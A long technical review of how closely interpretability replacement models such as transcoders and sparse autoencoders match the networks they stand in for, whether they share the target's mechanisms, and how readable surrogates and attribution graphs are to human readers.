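H is the original model's loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss with every number in the state set to zero. The autoencoder scored 98.2%. But by another measure Gao and colleagues used, GPT-4's loss with the autoencoder was equal to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

Both can be true, as a made-up example shows. Suppose GPT-4's loss is 2.00, erasing the state raises it to 12.00, and using the reconstruction instead gives 2.18. The loss recovered is then 9.82/10, or 98.2%. But loss falls slowly as training is scaled up, so lowering it from 2.18 to 2.00 could easily take ten times as much compute. The 0.18 increase is small compared with the damage from erasing the state but large compared with the differences between language models.

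Loss recovered is a skill score with a very weak reference, much like agreement measured against a constant answer. The reference is the model with its residual stream erased at one layer, which removes everything the earlier layers computed. Gao and colleagues warn that even a very poor reconstruction can score well against it. The compute measure has a stronger reference, but it requires knowing how loss depends on compute for that family of models.

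### A match of 98.7%

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure. It examines how Qwen-3 models store facts about a user, revise them and use them to answer questions. With a transcoder in every MLP layer, the most likely next token matched the original model's 98.7% of the time for the models with 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and 97.3% of the time for those with 4 and 8 billion.

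Each percentage is based on 150 prompts, 50 for each of the three tasks, so 98.7% is 148 of them. Only one token per prompt was tested, straight after the fixed opening of a structured answer. For revising a memory, the prompt allowed only four operations: add, update, delete or none. A match is much easier at such a position than in the middle of an ordinary sentence.

Mao and colleagues also do not specify whether the replacement model in their fidelity test had its error terms switched off, and they used error terms elsewhere in the study. The average KL divergence for the smallest model was 0.0004, roughly the effect of changing a probability from 90% to 91%. If the error terms were on and attention was frozen, such a close match was guaranteed, apart from rounding. They cite the 98.7% to rule out a poor transcoder as the reason they found no mechanism for extracting facts in the smallest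 model, but that argument works only if the error terms were off.

The three headline results differ in almost every respect.

| | Ameisen and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 18-layer test model | GPT-4 | Qwen-3 0.6B |
| Part replaced | Every MLP layer | Residual stream at one layer | Every MLP layer |
| Inputs | Varied text, predicted correctly with under 80% confidence | Texts of 64 tokens | 150 prompts about stored memories |
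| Measure | Same top token | Loss | Same top token |
| Result | 50% | 98.2% recovered, or 10% of the compute | 98.7% |

An autoencoder at one layer introduces a single error, which only the later layers can amplify, whereas replacing every MLP layer introduces a new error at each one. The table therefore doesn't show that the approximation of GPT-4 was about twice as good as that of the 18-layer model.

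### Errors compound across layers

Ameisen and colleagues trained their transcoder on the original model's internal states. In the full replacement model, the transcoder's error at the first layer changes the input to the second, so it has to work there from a state slightly different from any the original model would have produced. It adds another error at the second layer, and both errors carry into later layers.

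Suppose each of n layers adds an error of size e and enlarges the error it receives by a fraction g. If all the errors point the same way, the final error is

e × ((1 + g)ⁿ − 1) / g

For 17 layers and g = 0.1, the error at the output is about 40e. If later layers didn't enlarge earlier errors, it would be 17e, and if the errors also pointed in unrelated directions, it would be only about 4e. So replacement models that are equally accurate in each layer can have very different errors at the output.

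In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for two versions of CLIP, a vision transformer with 12 layers. Averaged over the layers, R² was between 0.85 and 0.95. Image classification accuracy held up when they replaced only the later layers, or when they replaced all layers but only for the summary token that represents the whole image. Accuracy clearly fell when they replaced every layer for every token.

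In some of the partial replacements, accuracy even rose, which means that the surrogate gave different answers from its target.

The fit was worst in the middle of the network. On one dataset, the best transcoder had an R² of at least 0.96 at the first and last layers and about 0.86 around layers 7 to 9. But Barez and colleagues describe middle layers as often the easiest to approximate, so researchers probably have to check which layers fit worst in each network.

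Most replacement models keep the original attention layers, which helps them match the network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse substitutes for both the attention and the MLP layers of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Each substitute explained more than 60% of the variance in its layer's output. These single-layer scores are weak evidence of which moves the program would choose with all 30 substitutes running in sequence.

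In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) replaced 32 MLP layers in the image generator FLUX.1 with substitutes that ran together, without error terms. The resulting images were qualitatively the same as the original model's but not identical. This is encouraging, but similar-looking images are a looser standard than matching tokens, and 41 of the generator's 57 blocks were unchanged.

### A better reconstruction can give worse predictions

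The size of an error in a layer matters less than whether later layers use the information it distorts. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show this with a very simple substitute for a transcoder. They kept only the most active of an MLP layer's own neurons, about 50 at a time, and set the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, the unexplained variance was at first above 1, which is worse than always predicting the layer's average output.

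Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one linear correction to the layer's output. With this correction, the model's predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original model's than they did with transcoders, although the reconstruction of the layer was still much worse. The pattern held for other models. They conclude that part of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without affecting what the model does.

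The comparison favours the neurons because their correction was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, the measure on which it did better, while the standard transcoder loss doesn't include that measure. Transcoders trained for it might do better. The result still shows that a replacement model with lower reconstruction error won't necessarily match the original model's predictions more closely. Loss recovered has a similar limit. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 autoencoders and found that gains in reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks, such as removing specific knowledge from a model.

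### Will larger transcoders close the gap?

Ameisen et al. and Gao et al. both found that adding features improved the match. But the formula that Gao et al. fitted to their GPT-4 results includes an error that remains however many features the autoencoder has to choose from. This error is about 20% of the variance when 32 features are active at a time, and still about 18% when 128 are. Gao et al. suggest that some of it may be unstructured noise, in which case failing to reproduce it might do little harm. It could also be structure that a short sum of fixed directions can't express.

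Larger models are also harder to match. With the number of active features held constant, Gao and colleagues needed more features in total to reach the same error on larger models of the GPT-4 family. The compute required for a cross-layer transcoder grows with roughly the square of the number of layers. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed the fidelity of cross-layer transcoders on large models as an open question, and advised checking it on the particular model and task before relying on the result.

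## Do replacement models reach their answers the way the original does?

A transcoder is trained to predict a layer's outputs, regardless of how the layer computes them. Matching the original model one layer at a time limits how much their methods can differ. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting. Two programs can sort a list by different methods, but if their memory must match after every step, they probably use the same one. Even so, Olah built a case in which a single-layer transcoder learned a different mechanism from its target. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, did the same for a cross-layer transcoder. In both cases, the researchers chose the target's calculation themselves, so they knew what a faithful transcoder should have learned.

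### A memorised example that the target never memorised

Olah's target takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It handles each number x with two ReLU units:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The training data consisted of lists in which each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these lists recovered the target's units almost exactly.

Olah then added one repeated input, p, whose first three numbers are 1 and whose other numbers are 0. At 5% of the data, this was enough to change what the transcoder learned. It gained a feature that responds specifically to p and writes the correct answer to all three outputs at once. The feature has the form

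ReLU(w(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

For instance, with w = 1 and b = 2, it outputs 1 on p and 0 if any of the three numbers is 0.

Memorising p incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, because it needs only one active feature on p where the ordinary solution needs three. Olah found that the feature's appearance depended on how often p occurred multiplied by how strongly training penalised active features. This target treats p like any other list, so the feature misrepresents it. A feature like this would be correct for a target that had memorised p, as language models probably do with some texts.

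### Comparing slopes as well as outputs

The target and the transcoder give the same outputs on p itself, so reconstruction error can't reveal the difference, but the Jacobian can. The Jacobian is a table of slopes whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when input j changes slightly. If the memorising feature is the only active one, the relevant parts of the two Jacobians at p are as follows.

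| Output | Target's slopes for x₁, x₂, x₃ | Transcoder's slopes for x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9, the target's outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1, while the transcoder's become 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Anyone who used the transcoder to explain y₂ would attribute part of it to x₁ and x₃, which don't affect y₂ in the target.

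Comparing weights can be misleading because layers with different weights can compute the same function. For example, reordering the units doesn't change what a layer computes, and neither does doubling a ReLU unit's input weights and bias while halving its output weights. These changes also leave the Jacobian the same.

Olah therefore proposes Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty to the transcoder's training loss:

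‖J_target − J_transcoder‖²

This penalty is the sum of the squared differences between all the entries of the two layers' Jacobians. In the table above it is 6, because six entries differ by 1. For a layer of Gemma 3 4B, which has 2,560 inputs and 2,560 outputs, the Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries at every token, so computing it in full would take far too much computation. It takes less to nudge the inputs of both layers in the same random direction and compare how the outputs move. The average over many directions gives the same penalty up to a constant factor.

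In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the memorising feature, but the features for the three numbers in p still came out slightly distorted. Olah also sees two difficulties with the method. First, a transcoder can artificially improve its match by adding features with large weights and very negative constants, which change the slopes a lot but are so weakly active that they are barely penalised. Second, an exact match may not be desirable in a real network, where each neuron helps to represent several features. When one feature is active, the Jacobian also contains small slopes belonging to the others, and a transcoder that matched it perfectly would have to reproduce those too. Olah describes the note as very preliminary.

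### Two steps become one

Lange and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and the first layer has four units:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1 and f is 0. The second layer has a single unit, which is 1 only if both pairs differ:

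i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced every output perfectly but used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four each activated for one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four detected that one of the pairs did not differ. The transcoder had replaced a two-step calculation with a one-step lookup table. Separate transcoders for each layer also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but they kept both steps because a transcoder for one layer cannot write to the next.

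The lookup table misrepresents what the answer depends on. Suppose that, on an input whose answer is true, someone sets e, f, g and h to zero after the first layer runs. In the network, i drops to ReLU(0 − 1), which is 0. The cross-layer transcoder still outputs 1, because it computes the answer directly from a, b, c and d.

Lange and colleagues trace the shortcut to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the size of a feature's output weights taken over all layers together. If a feature writes with size 1 to each of N layers, the combined size is √N, so a feature that writes to four layers counts as 2, while four separate features would count as 4. The tanh function in Anthropic's penalty further reduces the extra penalty for writing to more layers. With its constant c set to 1 and an activation of 1, a feature that writes to one layer has a penalty of tanh(1), or 0.76. Writing to a second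 layer adds 0.13, whereas a new feature would add another 0.76. Transcoders that keep a fixed number of the most active features have no penalty for writing to more layers.

The penalty also doesn't depend on how many features exist, as long as few are active at once, so lookup tables incur little penalty until the transcoder runs out of features. A table with one feature for each true case needs four features for two pairs of inputs, but about a million for 20 pairs. Lange and colleagues accept that many real computations may be too large to collapse in this way.

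They would prefer to fix this by adding up the sizes of the output weights layer by layer, so that the penalty for writing to N layers is N instead of √N. They had not tested this. A researcher who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how the active features were spread over the layers.

### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

To look for the same shortcut in a real language model, Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 with matching data and settings. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The theory predicts this pattern, but a faithful cross-layer transcoder might also produce it. Cross-layer transcoders are designed to represent a feature only once even if it persists through many layers, which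 also shifts activity towards the early layers.

One comparison on Gemma 2 2B used existing transcoders to trace which features influenced the most likely next token in a few dozen prompts. With a separate transcoder for each layer, all layers contributed about equally. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the influence came from the first two layers. The two sets of transcoders came from different developers, so other differences in training may have contributed to this gap.

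One prompt came from a common software licence, in which the word "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The separate transcoders had features for forms of "sell" and others that were active on lists of present-tense verbs. When the researchers suppressed the verb features, the model predicted "selling" instead, and the same change had a similar effect on a licence they had made up. This suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memory of the licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb features, and it made the model appear to have simply memorised the text.

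Nobody knows the true mechanism, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the extra step may be an artifact of the separate transcoders. The effect on the made-up licence is some evidence against this. Early readers also objected that one missing feature might be an accident of this transcoder.

### Many faithful features are copies of neurons

Even separate transcoders can match a layer's outputs much better than they recover its features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested them on a model whose true features were known. The transcoder's normalised error was only 0.01, but its features' output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones (1 is a perfect match). A sparse autoencoder did worse, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465.

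In a real language model the true features are unknown, but researchers can compare a transcoder with the layer's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for 13 open transcoders on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a feature a neuron feature if the directions it reads and writes both closely match those of the same neuron. Two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of the features in one family of transcoders, and the share rose with model size. These neuron features accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activity.

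They then compared the two Jacobians by taking the cosine similarity across all their entries. (For the two small tables of slopes above, it would be 0.58.) In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's was about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored the same, while all the other features scored about 0.05. Keeping just the layer's most active neurons, with no training, matched or beat the full transcoder in the later layers.

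Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted how many features of one had a close match in the other. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

| Features in the transcoder | Neuron features that recurred | Other features that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% |
| 128,000 | 94% | 5% |
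| 1 million | 91% | 1% |

If a feature describes something the layer really does, a second training run should usually find it again. By this test, most features in these transcoders are arbitrary. Many of them also stayed close to their random starting directions.

The result is less clear for transcoders that learn an activation threshold for each feature. In one with 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred but only 13,000 were neuron features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what the rest were. The Jacobian comparison also somewhat favours neurons, because the Jacobian of an MLP layer is a sum with one term for each neuron. The comparison covers only small changes to the input, and Olah's point about clutter applies here too. Still, if the other features together carried out the layer's computation in a different form, the similarity between their combined Jacobian and the layer's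 should be far higher than 0.05.

The closer match of lightly corrected neurons to the models' predictions supports the same conclusion, as does a test on Llama 3.1 8B in which removing the contributions of neuron features involved in arithmetic reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Transcoders did find some features that single neurons lack, such as those for particular word pairs, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents them.

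They also looked briefly at two cross-layer transcoders and found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. However, a feature that several layers compute together would not resemble a single neuron either.

### Is there only one mechanism to find?

All these comparisons assume that the target has one true mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. XOR can be computed in more than one way. For example, "a or b, but not both" gives the same answers as "a without b, or b without a".

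Researchers found 85 parts of a network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each part had an average of 536 consistent ways to label its units as logic gates. The researchers also started from two formulas for XOR and swapped internal values between inputs to find places in the network that behaved like each formula's intermediate steps. This gave 159 perfect fits, with some for each formula.

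Widening the hidden layers from two units to five increased the median number of explanations of the first kind from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one.

These counts overstate the disagreement. Two explanations count as rivals if they place the same formula in different units, and two parts of the network can differ by a single connection. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so a part of the network can easily pass the test.

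In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for similar ambiguity in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights. The questions required two steps, such as getting from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and gave them the values they had when the model answered only the first step. In most cases the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "France". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each question's 12 neurons and often found two that shared no neurons and each had this effect. This happened for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third.

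When a network has backup parts, a complete explanation could include both the main parts and the backups, so they are not necessarily rival mechanisms. Whether researchers find both depends on the test they use. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that disrupting one component at a time misses parts that work in parallel, because the others still supply the answer. Restoring one component at a time in a disrupted network finds these parallel parts but misses parts that work only in sequence.

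Setting neurons to zero can also have a large effect even if they don't carry information specific to the answer. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero and reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' values with their values from questions about other cities changed almost nothing. Their output was nearly constant, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

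Different circuits sometimes do the same thing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites research that found this, but reports that its own circuits were not interchangeable. Some of the ambiguity is also harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an interpretation is always relative to a level of detail, so one circuit can have several correct descriptions. For example, "it computes XOR" and a list of its gates can both describe the same circuit correctly.

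### Any algorithm can fit any network

Causal abstraction is a common standard for judging whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers match each step of the algorithm to part of the network's internal state. They run the network on one input, replace one of those parts with its value from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. This test is stricter than comparing ordinary outputs, and the cross-layer transcoder's lookup table would fail it.

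*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the standard becomes meaningless if researchers can translate between the network's state and the algorithm's steps in any way they like. Under the paper's assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task then fits any network that solves it. The two most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal states, and that every layer can still lead to every possible output. A sufficiently complicated translation can then identify the input from the state, compute what the algorithm would do, and choose a new state that produces the required answer, regardless of how the network computes its own answers.

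One test used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm being tested first determines the order of the names and then picks one. With a complicated translation between the algorithm and the language models, it fitted them with 100% accuracy even when the models had random weights and could not do the task.

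Two findings make this problem less serious. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear translations, the fit improved roughly as the model learned the task. Even the complicated translation did badly on test sentences with names that were not used to fit it. Transcoder features also have much less freedom than the translations in the theorem, because they read and write along fixed directions. But good results under intervention are evidence of a shared mechanism only if researchers restrict the translation or test it on new cases.

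### Does the mechanism matter if the predictions are right?

Some early readers of the cross-layer study argued that an unfaithful mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and asked for an example. A simple version of the lookup table, with one feature for each true case, provides one. The feature for a and c true, and b and d false, is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3). This table agrees with the network on all 16 inputs. But if a is 1.5, b is −1.5, and c and d are both 1, then e is 2 in the network, so i is 1, even though c and d are equal. Every feature in the table is 0, so the table's answer is 0.

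Méloux and colleagues consider a similar view, that differences in mechanism do not matter as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the network. On that view, it would not matter that a network has thousands of valid explanations.

Nobody can test a language model on every input, and a replacement model that agrees with it on the tested inputs may not agree on others. Friedman and colleagues' simplified bracket networks, for example, could diverge from the original when brackets were nested more deeply. A shared mechanism would be a reason to expect agreement on untested inputs, which is why Olah considers faithfulness so important.

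Control also requires predicting what happens when someone changes the network itself. A developer who used the cross-layer transcoder to work out how to disable the XOR network's answer would leave the second layer alone, even though deleting that layer's only unit would be enough.

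## Is a surrogate with high fidelity easy to understand?

A surrogate, like a distilled network, can match its target closely and still be just as hard to understand. The best student networks that Stanton and colleagues trained, for example, agreed with their targets on nearly 100% of images but had just as many weights.

Large decision trees have a similar problem. Suppose a lender's surrogate is a tree with 4,096 leaves, each 12 questions deep. A refused applicant can trace her own decision in 12 steps, but finding out whether more debt ever helps an applicant means comparing leaves all over the tree. Reading every leaf once, at ten seconds each, would take more than 11 hours. Trees that exactly reproduce ReLU networks can be far larger.

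### Measuring ease

The easiest measure of understandability to compute is size, which a computer can calculate while fitting the surrogate. But it is often unclear what to count. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) remark in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that a tree with 5,000 nodes is surely harder to follow than one with five, but that it is unclear whether reducing the number of nodes matters more than shortening the average path.

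Researchers can also give people a model or an explanation, ask them questions about it, and record how long they take to answer and how often they are wrong. Some of these tests measure simulatability, or how well people can predict the model's outputs. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, then predict what the model would do if the input were changed in a particular way. People can often guess the output from common sense, so careful researchers also test them without the explanation and report the difference.

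Fidelity and ease both limit how well a surrogate helps someone predict the target. Let f be the surrogate's fidelity and c the share of cases in which the user works out the surrogate's output correctly. For yes-or-no decisions, if the two kinds of error are unrelated, the user predicts the target correctly with probability

fc + (1 − f)(1 − c)

The second term covers cases where the two errors cancel. If a surrogate has 94% fidelity and people apply it correctly 95% of the time, they predict the target correctly in 90% of cases. If another has 99% fidelity but people apply it correctly only 80% of the time, they predict the target correctly in 79% of cases. The surrogate with lower fidelity is more useful here because people make fewer mistakes with it.

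### What slows readers down

Lage and colleagues tested which kinds of complexity matter most. They wrote if-then rules about which foods or medicines suited various fictional aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analysed the answers of 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions. The table shows how much each change to the rules added to the time people took to answer correctly.

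| Change | Medicines | Foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more term in each rule's output | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more new concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

Each new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that came up repeatedly in the rules, took readers about as long as five or six extra lines. This effect was statistically significant for both foods and medicines. The effects of lines and terms were significant for only one of them, and the effect of repetition was significant for neither. Counting lines would therefore miss much of what slowed people down. The comparison between concepts and lines slightly exaggerates the difference, because readers needed every concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that didn't apply.

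People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules named each concept and defined it on its own line than when the rules spelled out the combination it stood for wherever it occurred. The researchers had expected the opposite.

People also took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to say whether a change in the input would affect the result than to work out the result itself, and they made more mistakes. A refused loan applicant is likely to ask the first kind of question. The changes to the rules had no clear effect on accuracy, probably because participants were told to put accuracy ahead of speed.

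### Eight visible weights can be worse than none

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. They used the model itself, not a surrogate, so fidelity was not an issue.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Each was given a model that used either two features, floor area and the number of bathrooms, or eight, with its weights either shown or hidden. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models' rounded predictions were the same for almost all the apartments. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what their model would predict for new ones.

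People who saw the two-feature model's weights made the best guesses. Those who saw the eight-feature model's weights made the worst, even though they had all the information needed to calculate the prediction. They did worse than people who saw no weights and had to rely on the practice examples. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole US, gave the same results. The researchers had predicted the two-feature model's advantage, but they noticed the poor results for the eight-feature model only afterwards.

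Seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing the model's mistakes. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's prediction was much too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected the prediction less than people who could not. In the fourth experiment, this difference nearly disappeared when people saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment.

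A model with eight weights is tiny by machine learning standards. A surrogate that small would score very well on any measure of size, but these participants could not use it well in their heads.

### Do explanations help people predict the target?

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested explanations of neural networks that classified film reviews or predicted people's incomes from tabular data. They analysed 2,166 answers from 29 students, ten of whom took part twice. The students predicted the networks' outputs before and after seeing explanations. Half of those outputs were wrong, so a student who always gave the correct label would score only 50%.

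Without explanations, the students were right 70.7% of the time on incomes and 62.7% on reviews. The table shows the change in percentage points after they saw explanations.

| Explanation | Incomes | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| Similar typical example | +1.7 | +3.7 |
| Edits that reverse the output | +5.3 | −1.9 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 |

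Only the gain from LIME on the income data was statistically significant. The margins of error were about 9 to 13 points, so the study could have missed useful effects. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, typical examples raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points, which was also significant. In total, two of the 20 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

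A readable explanation can be useless for predicting what a model will do. In one example, a network rated the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Students had to predict the rating after "bittersweet" was changed to "teary" and two other words were replaced. The anchor explanation was the single word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied to the edited review. LIME gave all three replaced words tiny weights, which suggested that the rating would stay positive, but it became negative. Only 7 of the students' 13 predictions were right.

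The students also rated how well each explanation conveyed the reasons for an output. These ratings did not predict whether the students would answer correctly. For reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on a seven-point scale went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. So asking people whether an explanation is clear may not show whether it helps them.

A more recent experiment found a similar gap between confidence and understanding. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, an older language model, would answer yes-or-no questions. Participants saw its answer to one question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then predicted its answer to a variation, such as the same question about a sports car. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence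 rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. A readable surrogate could create the same false confidence, although this experiment tested a model's explanations of itself rather than surrogates.

### Testing explanations on language models instead of people

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so some researchers use another model in place of the reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains two "agent" models to predict the target's outputs, one with explanations in its input and one without. The simulatability score is

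agreement with explanations − agreement without explanations

Each agent is a surrogate, so the score is the difference between two fidelities. Earlier research found that such scores correlate with people's judgements of usefulness. But the agents have the same architecture as the target, and a neural network might benefit from explanations that no person could follow.

Another difficulty with using a language model as the reader is that it may already be able to do the task. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used four language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers that sorted, for example, biographies by profession. Again, half of the classifiers' outputs were wrong. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, the language models still predicted more than 70% of the outputs on several datasets, so they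 must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes themselves. Explanations slightly improved the predictions of three of the models and worsened those of the fourth.

An explanation can score well without describing how the classifier decides, even when names such as "surgeon" are replaced with labels such as "Class 0" to make the reader use the explanation. Poché and colleagues tested a fake explanation that only named the class the classifier had chosen. With the names hidden, it scored higher than every real concept-based explanation they tested, because it revealed which label meant "surgeon".

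Results from language models can also differ greatly from results with people. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a stronger language model, about 31 for a weaker one, and 2 for people. The language models could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from answering more often.

### Complexity depends on the reader

Colombini, Bonchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Foundation of Interpretable Equivariant Surrogate Models*, argue that a model's complexity depends on the observer. In their framework, each observer assigns a complexity to every building block of a model, and the model's complexity is the sum of these values. For example, a cardiologist might assign a low complexity to a question about an ECG, while a patient would assign a high one. A surrogate explains a target to an observer if its outputs are close enough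 to the target's and it is no more complex than the target for that observer.

The framework explains why there is no universal measure of complexity, but it doesn't provide the numbers a real reader would assign. Adding up the blocks is also a simplification, because it counts a repeated block every time, although repetition had no clear effect on the readers in the alien experiments. A surrogate can also be less complex than its target and still be too complex for anyone to read.

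Colombini and colleagues illustrate the argument with models that recognise handwritten digits. The target was a convolutional network, which checks for the same small patterns throughout an image. The simpler models included ordinary networks with few hidden units and models that compare the image with cut-outs from training images and add up weighted match scores. The table shows how often each simpler model agreed with the target and gives two measures of each simpler model's complexity.

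| Model | Parameters | Nonlinear functions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 cut-outs | 990 | 100 | 89.3% |
| 170 cut-outs | 1,710 | 180 | 92.4% |
| 500 cut-outs | 5,010 | 510 | 92.5% |
| 4 hidden units | 3,190 | 14 | 80.3% |
| 5 hidden units | 3,985 | 15 | 86.1% |
| 7 hidden units | 5,575 | 17 | 89.6% |
| 20 hidden units | 15,910 | 30 | 93.5% |
| 40 hidden units | 31,810 | 50 | 93.6% |
| No hidden units | 7,850 | 10 | 90.9% |
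| Target | 228,010 | 37,578 | |

The number of parameters and the number of nonlinear functions can rank the same models in opposite orders. The model with 98 cut-outs has the fewest parameters, but it has ten times as many nonlinear functions as the network without hidden units. Neither count includes the pixels in the cut-outs, which a reader would also have to look at.

For the networks with hidden units, the curve rises steeply and then flattens. Going from 4 to 7 units adds 9.3 percentage points of agreement, while going from 20 to 40 adds only 0.1. But every network on the curve is too large for people to follow. Even the smallest model in the table has 990 parameters, compared with the eight weights that confused people in the apartment experiments, or the limit of around a hundred suggested by Maratea and Ferone. The network without hidden units looks simple if we count only its ten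 nonlinear functions, but to read it, a person has to look at ten weights for each of 784 pixels.

The agreement figures are only a rough guide. The researchers trained the simpler models on the true labels, and training them on the target's outputs might have raised agreement. Some figures also conflict with the reported accuracies. The model with 500 cut-outs was 96.6% accurate and the target was 97.8% accurate, so if both were tested on the same images, they must have agreed on at least 94.4% of them, but the reported agreement is 92.5%.

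### How readable are attribution graphs?

Replacement models raise the same problem on a larger scale. An attribution graph shows how a replacement model's active features lead to one output on one prompt. Its nodes include the features and the prompt's tokens, and its edges are the direct effects between nodes. Ameisen and colleagues report that even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, which can still be hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

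For one prompt about an acronym, they published graphs pruned to four sizes. Removed nodes count as errors in the completeness score.

| Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

Each extra node adds less completeness as the graph grows. Between 137 and 236 nodes, each one adds only about a tenth as much as between 27 and 55. The most readable version of the graph is missing over 40% of the input to the important nodes.

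Even 27 nodes are a lot to take in, so the researchers group related features by hand and draw a diagram of the groups. For the acronym "DAG", for example, they combined three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, because all three help the model produce a D. These diagrams are the most readable form of the explanation, but the researchers did not measure how much of the model's behavior they capture, partly because the diagrams often leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting.

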